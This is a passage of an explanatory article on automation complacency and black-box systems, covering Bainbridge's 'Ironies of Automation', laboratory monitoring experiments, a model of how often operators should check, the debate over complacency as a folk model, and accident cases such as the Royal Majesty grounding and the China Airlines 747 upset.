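# Automation complacency and the black-box problem: how operators of smart systems lose awareness of system state

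## What a person supervising a machine needs to know

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often, or less well, than the task requires, so that its faults go unnoticed or are found late. Researchers have studied it mostly in aviation, but also among drivers, clinicians, ships' officers and people who direct AI software. It matters because most smart systems, meaning machines that use software to sense, decide and act, still leave a person responsible for the outcome. This person is the operator, whether the machine is an airliner, a car or a program that writes code. To supervise the machine, the operator needs to know its state: what it is doing, on what data, towards what goal, and how close it is to its limits. Operators lose track of that state because they check less when the machine has usually been right, and because the machine shows too little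 for checking to help.

On 27 July 2026, a 78-year-old man followed his Volvo's satellite navigation into the Bavarian Alps near Krün, heading for a mountain pasture. The Polish news report *Polak zaufał nawigacji. Jego auto zawisło nad potokiem w Alpach* (Interia) says the forest road narrowed and then became a steep footpath. He kept driving until his wheels slid off the sides of a wooden footbridge. Antenne Bayern's *Navi lotst Autofahrer auf Fußweg* reports that firefighters and a towing company took about four hours to recover the car, and that police opened proceedings against him for a minor offence.

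The driver could see plenty of evidence through his windscreen, but his device probably gave him much less. A typical navigation screen shows a line and the next turn, but not whether the map records the width of the path ahead. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected news stories about 158 serious incidents involving navigation devices, in which 52 people died. Missing or wrong information about the road, such as its width, its surface or the clearance under a bridge, played a part in 53% of the incidents where they could identify a technological cause. The proportions are rough because newspapers favour deadly accidents.

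Lin and colleagues warn against blaming drivers alone. But a team that analysed similar incidents with Swiss public funding wants drivers to take more of the responsibility, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. More careful drivers would address one half of the problem, and better maps and displays would address the other.

### From controller to supervisor

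A person controlling a machine by hand sets a goal, acts, watches the result and corrects. For example, a plant operator wants a tank at 80 degrees, and the gauge reads 76. She opens the steam valve, watches the needle climb, and eases the valve back at 79 to avoid overshooting. If she had turned the valve the wrong way, she would have seen the needle drop and turned it back. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people in manual control often get enough feedback within a few seconds to correct their own errors.

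An automatic controller runs this loop by itself. It compares the gauge with the target and moves the valve, while the operator types in "80" and turns to other things. Her work is now supervisory control: she sets goals for the machine, monitors it and steps in when needed. A slip of hers has also become harder to notice. If she types 90, the controller will pursue the wrong target as smoothly as the right one. (The psychologist Donald Norman later built a whole critique of automation on missing feedback of this kind.)

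The operator also stops seeing the corrections she once used to judge how the plant was doing. Suppose scale builds up on the heating coil. The controller opens the valve a little further each day, so the gauge stays at 80. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature falls. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it, hiding the trend until it is beyond control.

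How much of the loop the machine takes over is its degree of automation. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of complacency research for the American non-profit MITRE, reproduces a ten-level scale that David Kaber and Mica Endsley published in 1997. They split a task into four functions and asked who performs each. Five of the ten levels give the idea:

| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
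|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber and Endsley use "supervisory control" only for level 9, a narrower meaning than usual. Monitoring is the last function the human gives up, so as automation increases, the operator's job gets closer to just monitoring.

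### Situation awareness

Watching is useful only if the operator learns what is going on. Endsley calls this knowledge situation awareness and divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver on a mountain track has to see that the track is narrowing, understand that it has become a footpath, and foresee that the car may not fit the next bridge. The operator of a smart system needs all three levels for the machine as well as for the world. A pilot must know where the mountain is and what the autopilot is about to do, which depends on its mode (the setting that determines how it behaves).

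People can lose awareness at any level. Endsley classified the errors in a set of aviation accidents from 1989 to 1992, which Gawron tabulates. In one, an aircraft ran out of fuel. Endsley put the crew's errors at the second and third levels, because they misjudged the significance of what they knew and failed to project how much time they had left. The air traffic controller's problem was at the first level, because he or she did not have the data.

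Debra Jones and Endsley then applied the method to 143 incidents that American aviation staff had reported between 1986 and 1992. The largest category was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the person. The reports were voluntary, so the counts depend on what people noticed and chose to write down, and presumably leave out lapses that nobody discovered.

### Complacency, automation bias and trust

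Those incident reports came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and so did an early and influential definition of "complacency". According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces American aviation rules, asked NASA to run the system because NASA had no enforcement powers. The system opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, mostly from pilots and air traffic controllers. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) already listed growing automation among the less obvious problems the reports had revealed.

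Gawron gives the reporting system's definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a behaviour and a false belief, and later writers added more. According to SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, critics complain that the literature has equated complacency with overconfidence, a low index of suspicion and the loss of situation awareness.

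It is safer to define complacency by how a supervisor checks the machine than by whether she knows what it is doing. By this definition, a plant operator who stops reading a gauge because it has been steady for a month is complacent, whatever she feels about it. A Flight Safety Foundation article (2010) instead infers from existing definitions that complacency occurs when the supervisor is unaware of the machine's current or impending actions. Its example is the American Airlines crew who did not notice what their Boeing 757's automation was doing before the fatal crash near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. But a crew can check diligently and still be unaware if the display hides what they need, so calling every such case complacency blames the crew before anyone has examined the display.

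Automation bias is a different lapse, in which operators rely on the machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the prescribing software raised no alert. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which the operator follows bad advice. One driver in the collection of Lin and colleagues steered her car into a swamp. "This was the road it told me to take," she explained, adding that she did not know the area.

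Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will perform well, and it does not determine what a person does. A pilot who trusts an autopilot completely may still read the instruments at set intervals, and a nurse who distrusts an infusion pump may not check it because four other patients need her. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley treat trust as one of several influences on whether people use automation, along with mental workload and risk, and they find large differences between individuals. They call over-reliance "misuse". Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

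Complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays the central part in each. Both affect experts as well as novices.

### Two kinds of black box

Watching a display more closely helps only if the display shows some sign of the failure. At 14:50 on 16 May 1976, the radar data processing at Miami's air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The warning that should have marked the display as frozen also failed, so the controllers saw a picture that looked normal, as Billings and colleagues recorded. Checking the screen twice as often would not have revealed the problem, at least until somebody noticed that nothing on it was moving.

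A black box is a system whose inner state its user cannot see or cannot understand. The Miami radar was a black box because controllers could not see its state, even though that state was knowable. A program change fixed this by giving them a much fuller set of fault messages.

A learned model is a black box for another reason. Its developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. They can print out every number and still be unable to explain fully why the model gave a particular answer. A better screen does not solve this, because nobody is sure what it should show. The Miami controllers needed a warning light, but a doctor who receives a learned model's verdict on a scan needs to know the reason for it, and there may be no explanation that is both true to the model's workings and short enough to read.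 A product can be a black box in both ways. For instance, a car might use a learned model to recognise obstacles and have a dashboard that does not show which ones it has recognised.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained why the supervisor's position is so weak well before learned models were common. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants. In her account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that tends to include the hardest ones, such as diagnosing a fault that nobody foresaw. Bainbridge also counted designers' own errors as a major source of operating problems.

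These leftover tasks demand skill, but automation removes the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. An inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who spends long enough watching an automatic system becomes inexperienced again. When he takes over, the process starts to oscillate, and he cannot tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own poor control. People take over when something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

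Knowledge fades in much the same way. People easily recall what they use often, but they don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Supervisors also need to know what the plant is doing right now, and this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

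The operator's remaining job is to monitor the machine, which is hard to do for long. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's studies of how long people can keep watch for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

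Bainbridge's last step applies even to an operator who never tires. The computer is there because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, it is unclear by what standard the operator should overrule them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. Her partial remedy was to have the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. Designers may not have that option with a learned model.

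The paper's argument rests on other people's studies, and some steps are better supported than others. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare events, and many operators have busier work. Bainbridge also reported results that count against preferring manual control in every case. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator, a more complex setting, overall control was better with the autopilot. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted an automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

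In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge disputed the belief that automation makes the operator's competence less important. Operators get practice on the job when alarms are frequent. The most successful automated systems rarely need human intervention, so she wrote that they may require the greatest investment in operator training.

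## Why people stop checking a reliable machine

Ten years after Bainbridge's paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor a machine while doing other work and counted how many of its failures they caught. Their paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented the results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

### The engine-monitoring experiments

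Forty people took part in two experiments, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each person had three tasks at once. They steered a drifting marker back onto a target, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady, and were responsible for a set of engine gauges. A program detected gauges that strayed out of range and reset them. When it missed one, the person had to notice and press a key.

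Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The program caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for one group and nine (56%) for another. For a third group, it alternated between the two levels from block to block. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions.

People whose program's reliability stayed constant noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose program alternated between high and low reliability noticed 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The number of failures cannot explain it, because the alternating program missed four or five malfunctions per block on average, between the two missed by the more reliable constant program and the seven missed by the less reliable one. If frequent failures kept people alert, the alternating group should have scored between the other two.

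Surprisingly, people did not watch the poor program closely either, although it missed seven of every 16 malfunctions and would not ordinarily be called reliable. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a machine that behaves consistently, whether or not it is usually right.

In the second experiment the gauges were the only task, and detection was nearly perfect whether or not the program's reliability varied. People could therefore read the gauges and keep watching them for half an hour, which suggests that the competing tasks caused most of the misses in the first experiment. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited may still hold for quieter displays, since these gauges went wrong more than once a minute.

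### Testing other explanations

The program in these experiments failed at least 12 times an hour, but an airline pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore ran a version with a single failure per session. People doing several tasks still missed it, and were more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes of the half hour than in the first ten. So complacency does not depend on unrealistically frequent failures. But the decline over the session resembles the ordinary fading of vigilance, and the experiment does not cleanly separate complacency from that effect.

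People can look straight at a gauge and not take in what it shows. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges from the side of the screen to the centre, and the effect remained. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the automated task over the manual one, so that anybody steering the marker was also looking at the gauges, and people still missed failures. This second experiment is the most telling of the display experiments because it rules out where people look as the only cause.

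Where people look does matter in other settings. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an aid that predicted when two aircraft would pass too close together. When the aid missed one of these conflicts, controllers were worse at spotting it than when they worked without the aid, and those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. This is evidence against another explanation, that people see the problem but wait for the machine to deal with it.

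These controllers were professionals, and researchers have found the same effect in pilots, so inexperience is not the cause. Simple practice does not cure it either, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review by Parasuraman and Manzey. (Training that includes deliberate failures is a different matter.)

The explanation that survives these tests is based on attention. A person with several tasks has to divide limited attention between them. The manual tasks need it constantly, because the marker drifts off target within moments if nobody steers, but the automated task needs none as long as the machine works. People therefore shift their attention to the manual tasks, and they tend to keep it there because most checks of the machine find nothing wrong. For this reason, the review treats competition from manual tasks as a condition of complacency.

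More recent experiments support parts of this account. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. That makes sense if attention is what limits detection, because a false alarm draws the operator's attention to the display, while the operator can only discover a miss by deciding to look. Detection was also worse under high workload.

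*Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (2022), a brain-recording study, found that brain activity associated with monitoring weakened the longer people supervised an automated system. The researchers suggest that this weakening could become a marker of operators falling out of the loop, meaning that they are no longer involved enough to notice trouble or take over. The evidence is indirect, because weaker brain activity does not by itself show that anyone missed a fault.

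### Trust, first failures and the 70% threshold

A simpler theory is that people stop checking because they trust the machine. If so, people who score higher on a trust questionnaire should miss more of the machine's failures, but the evidence for this is patchy.

Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 students performed much the same three tasks. Students who scored above the median on a 20-item scale of "complacency potential" did worse at monitoring the automation, but also at tracking, which they did by hand. Scores on the scale correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs (0.71). The scale may therefore measure difficulty concentrating rather than complacency.

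A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), tested trust more directly in 17 Army aviators. It used a later version of the same kind of flight simulation, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Aviators who were generally inclined to trust technology also reported more trust in this system, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept the system's prompts to switch on automation when their workload was higher, and to hand over tasks that were constantly changing, such as tracking. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. It also measured how much the aviators used the automation, which doesn't show how well they checked it.

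The psychologist Christopher Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, reports that the correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it is positive but often low. People sometimes do a task themselves because they enjoy it, even though they trust the machine, or use a machine they distrust because their company requires it.

Wickens also stresses the first failure. If an automated system fails in 0.1% of uses, failures are certain across all users, but a typical user may never see one and so does not expect it. Some experiments have found that people handle the first failure much worse than later ones, while others have found no difference. Surprise cannot fully explain the missed failures in the 1993 experiment. The better of the two constant programs failed 24 times over the four sessions, and the poorer one 84 times, yet people kept missing most of the failures.

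The mixed results may reflect how people learn about reliability. Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments with 240 participants whose only task was to classify vessels with an automated aid. Their results favoured a model in which people adjust their estimate of the aid's reliability after each outcome, in proportion to how wrong the estimate was, and adjust it faster when conditions are changing. In a simplified version, suppose an operator starts with an estimate of 50% and closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and each outcome. After 30 correct answers, the estimate is about 98%. One failure cuts it to 88%, and it takes 16 or 17 more correct answers to recover. A first failure would then make the operator sharply but temporarily more cautious, and whether an experiment detects this would depend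 on when the next failure comes. They also found large differences in how individuals learn, which would blur the pattern further.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier studies of diagnostic aids and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. This widely quoted threshold concerns whether an aid is useful, not when complacency begins. The 1993 program was only 56% reliable, and people still monitored it poorly.

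Later work suggests treating 70% as a rough average. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that judged whether a signal was present and was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% one did not, which fits a threshold between 60% and 85%. But people can also make too little use of a good machine. Earlier studies of this kind had found that people with an aid fall well short of the best performance it makes possible, and Bartlett and McCarley set out to test how widely that holds.

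### How often should an operator check?

None of these experiments shows how much the participants should have checked. Constant checking would be unreasonable, because each check takes time from other tasks. A simple model of a hypothetical system, with invented numbers, illustrates the tradeoff.

Suppose an operator checks a machine every T hours, and each check costs her c minutes of other work. Checking then costs c/T minutes per hour. The machine fails λ times per hour on average, and each failure does damage worth L minutes of work for every hour that it goes unnoticed. A failure can begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts half an interval, T/2, before she finds it. The expected damage is therefore λLT/2 per hour, and the total is:

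cost per hour = c/T + λLT/2

Checking more often reduces the second term and increases the first. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/λL)

If a check takes half a minute, the machine fails once in 1,000 hours, and each hour of unnoticed failure loses 60 minutes of work, then T is about 4 hours. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers.

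| Situation | Best interval between checks | Average time before she notices a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Failures ten times rarer | 13 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Each check costs four times as much | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| An unnoticed failure costs 100 times as much | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |

An operator who follows the best schedule for the rarer failures will take six and a half hours, on average, to notice one. Checking more often would waste effort, although an investigator who looked only at the delay would probably call her complacent. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding how often to read AI-written code closely.

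The third row is relevant to the 1993 result. Someone steering a marker and managing fuel does worse at those tasks when they also look at the gauges, so it makes sense to look less often. When the gauges are the only task, looking has almost no downside, and the best policy is to watch them all the time, as people did in the second experiment.

The model may also explain why people fail to correct bad habits. If the operator checks half as often as she should, her total cost rises by only 25%. With one failure every 1,000 hours, she sees about two in a working year, so she is unlikely to notice the difference. But if she believes that failures are 100 times rarer than they are, she will check every 41 hours instead of every four, and her total cost will be about five times the minimum.

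The simple formula assumes that the operator knows the failure rate and that the rate stays the same, so it cannot explain why the alternating program kept people alert. If people had known each program's failure rate and checked accordingly, those with the poor constant program would have checked the most. When the rate may change, a check also shows how well the machine is working now, so it is reasonable to keep checking a machine that was working well ten minutes ago. This fits the finding of Strickland and colleagues that people learn faster when conditions are changing.

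### Is infrequent checking complacency?

This model illustrates an objection that Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They argued that missing a signal does not show complacency, because even someone who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal operator would check and show that the real one checked less. Moray and Inagaki also thought that the word "complacency" prejudges who is at fault, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

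In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the best way to divide attention between the tasks in the flight simulation and assigned a penalty to departures from it. By their calculation, people should check the automation equally often however reliable it is. This result differs from the square-root formula above, which assumes that damage builds up for as long as a failure goes unnoticed. The formula need not hold for a task that scores each malfunction as either caught or missed.

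Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to published data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation began far from the most efficient way to divide their attention and slowly approached it. They concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring, since growing complacency should have made it worse. Their result weakens the usual explanation that operators gradually relax, but it does not show that people monitored well.

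Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may also stop tracking how reliable a machine is and rely on an earlier judgement, because updating that judgement takes effort. This might be a sensible way to cope with a heavy workload, but it would leave the operator with an outdated estimate if the machine got worse. The team's own experiments involved only one task, so the suggestion still needs testing.

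The model helps to separate the reasons an operator may check too little. She may underestimate how often the machine fails, or how much harm a failure would do. She may judge both correctly and still neglect the machine because she is absorbed in something else. Or she may check at the best interval for herself while others bear most of the loss. A passenger would want the pilot to use a much larger L than the pilot's own inconvenience. The employer also affects the best interval, because an operator with more work gives up more to make each check. She still counts as complacent by the definition used here, though that seems unfair when her workload is the reason she checks less. The model lets researchers calculate "what the task requires".

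### The dispute over folk models

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that only seems to explain behaviour. An investigator may be told that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, when the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed the warning. Dekker and Hollnagel said that such terms replace one vague word with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts. As a result, no observation could prove the explanation wrong, and people can apply it to almost any accident.

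On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in the Everglades near Miami while its crew were dealing with a problem with a landing-gear light. Gawron cites the crash as an example of distraction by another task, while Wickens lists it as over-reliance on the autopilot. Both descriptions may be true, but they suggest different remedies. Airlines could address distraction by having one pilot always watch the instruments, and over-reliance by teaching pilots how the autopilot can fail.

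Investigators cite complacency just as often where there is no automation to monitor. Aerossurance reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in the British Rail Accident Investigation Branch's analysis of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, present in 75% of cases. As Aerossurance notes, that figure depends on investigators having used the category consistently, and some may have found it a convenient label.

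Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three related concepts that the critics had also attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each of these separately from how well a person performs. For example, researchers can pause a simulation and ask what the operator knows, or record her heart rate or brain activity. They can therefore use these concepts to make predictions that could prove false, which they could not do with mere labels.

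This reply is stronger for situation awareness and workload than for complacency. The 1993 study measured complacency by the number of failures people missed, which is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. The eye-tracking studies avoid this by recording how often people look at the automated display, independently of whether they catch the fault. But the experiment with overlaid tasks shows that people can look without noticing. Researchers therefore need both measures, as well as an estimate of how much checking would have been enough.

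Formal models are another answer to the charge that nobody could prove the idea wrong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation, built from a network of simple connected units, that reproduces several of the main findings: the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the influence of task complexity and the effect of periodically handing control back to the person. Reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones, but a simulation still makes specific predictions that an experiment could contradict.

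Researchers have also started to divide complacency into parts, as Dekker and Hollnagel recommended. A 2026 study of people supervising an automated system, *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, distinguishes between people who have turned away from the task and people who are still doing it but are less alert, and looks for different eye movements in each case. If the distinction holds up, giving operators less other work might help with the first problem but not the second.

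The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones has proposed that investigators stop using the word "complacency" in accident reports and instead ask whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, why they accepted it. Aerossurance applies this to a near miss beside the railway at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, on 14 May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running. After lunch they did so again without arranging for the line to be closed. Everyone on the team later agreed that complacency had played a part. An investigator using Innes-Jones's questions would ask how much the first safe walk had lowered the team's estimate of the danger, and how much trouble it would have been to close the line.

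## How small errors build up unseen

An operator who seldom checks a machine can still catch an obvious fault when she looks. Drift, which is error that grows in steps too small to notice, is harder to catch because each check shows nearly the same picture as the last. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it to be, after the error had been growing for a day and a half.

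### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left St George's, Bermuda, shortly after noon on 9 June, bound for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the positions from the ship's two radio navigation receivers, one using GPS satellites and the other Loran-C stations on land. The positions agreed to within about a mile.

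By 12:52 the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose. It ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, but investigators could not establish what had loosened it. After one brief recovery, the receiver lost the satellites for the rest of the voyage and switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and measured speed. The estimate did not include drift from wind and current.

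The audible warning was one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. The receiver's screen then showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position. These letters stayed on the screen but were much smaller than the normal status information. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

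The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blanks or a position that stopped changing. Raytheon had designed the receiver to keep sending estimated positions under the GPS label, because the industry's data standard had no code for dead reckoning. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as if they came from satellites, and it no longer corrected for wind and current.

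The one remaining automatic safeguard was a loud alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. But once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed log. Their results matched almost perfectly however far the ship strayed, so the alarm could not sound.

The officers had learned to depend on that alarm. During earlier GPS failures, the radar map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded, so silence suggested that the GPS was working. The NTSB describes this habit of waiting for a backup alarm instead of reading the main indicator as "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry.

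### Half a knot

The ship went about 17 nautical miles off track in 33.5 hours, an average drift of roughly half a knot. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, and wind pushing on the ship's tall sides would have added to the drift. At a forward speed of 14 knots, a sideways drift of half a knot changes a ship's path by about two degrees, which nobody could have noticed by looking at the open sea.

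| Time since the failure | Error at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16 metres |
| 13 minutes | 200 metres |
| 1 hour | 0.5 miles |
| 24 hours | 12 miles |
| 33.5 hours | 17 miles |

The 200-metre alarm would have sounded within a quarter of an hour if it had compared the estimated position with an accurate, independent one. Loran-C was independent but less precise near Bermuda, where the navigator expected it to differ from the GPS by half a mile to a mile. An alarm comparing the two might have needed a limit of two miles to avoid constant false alarms. The position error would have exceeded that limit after about four hours, with more than a day to spare.

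### Checks that shared the same error

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the figures from the GPS receiver. The chart therefore agreed with the radar map, which used the same wrong data. The chief officer testified that he had also compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. At the average rate of drift, the difference should have been more than 14 miles by then. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

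At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, well to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

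His lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports and took no action. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) points out that a chart would have shown him there should be no shallow water ahead if the ship was in the traffic lane. The depth alarm was no help because it was still on its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

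The ship hit a shoal east of Nantucket Island at 22:25. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, their training, the design of the equipment and the last officer's failure to act. Drift only explains why the first day passed without suspicion. By the last evening, the error was large and there was plenty of evidence of it outside the window.

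### When a controller hides the fault

The Royal Majesty's autopilot had stopped correcting for a disturbance. An autopilot that corrects well for a disturbance can also hide trouble, as Bainbridge warned, because its corrections keep the effects from showing.

Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft to one side with a force that grows by one unit a minute, and the autopilot can push back with up to 20 units. Only the force that the autopilot fails to cancel moves the aircraft.

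| Minute | Disturbance | Autopilot's correction | Force left over | Correction in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

A pilot who watches only whether the aircraft is flying straight sees nothing wrong for 20 minutes. The autopilot then reaches its limit, and the force it can't counter grows every minute, so the pilot soon loses control unless he finds another way to counter it. A gauge showing the autopilot's correction would rise from the first minute. A pilot who noticed this at minute 10 would have ten minutes to find the cause before the autopilot reached its limit. Switching off the autopilot without knowing about the correction is also dangerous, because doing so at minute 15 would release 15 units of force at once.

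Something similar happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747 on 19 February 1985, though much faster. The aircraft was at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, with 274 people on board when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust turned the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder and could only turn the control wheel, which tilts the wings. Flight-recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986) show how the correction grew:

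| Time | Control wheel, degrees to the left | Angle of the wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7 | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20 | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9 (the autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9 | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22 | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20 | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds, the autopilot's correction more than tripled while the angle of the wings barely changed. Once the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft began rolling to the right. The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50, and the aircraft rolled over and dived. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries, and the aircraft lost large parts of its tail.

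*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) uses this accident as an example of compensation, describing a slow loss of power that left the crew too little time to find the cause. According to the NTSB, however, the flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had failed. The captain was preoccupied with the aircraft's falling speed, and he did not see the control wheel turning because it was not part of his regular instrument scan. The autopilot had therefore hidden how close it was to its limit, but not the engine failure.

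Norman's other example of compensation, which ended better, comes from a February 1987 incident report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A three-engine airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the flight engineer noticed the fuel level falling in tank 3, although all the engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft started to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance, and none of the three crew had noticed the wheel turning until the falling fuel level made them suspicious.

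### Detecting a slow trend

Norman criticised alarms that sound when a single instrument crosses a single threshold. In the worked example, an alarm on the aircraft's deviation would stay silent for 20 minutes. An alarm on the autopilot's correction would be better, but a threshold of 15 units would give only five minutes' warning. Lowering it to three would give 17 minutes, but ordinary turbulence might then set off the alarm so often that the crew would learn to ignore it. An alarm that reacts only to a single long glance away from the road also relies on one threshold, so it misses a driver who takes many short glances.

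A cumulative-sum test avoids much of this tradeoff by adding up small deviations over time:

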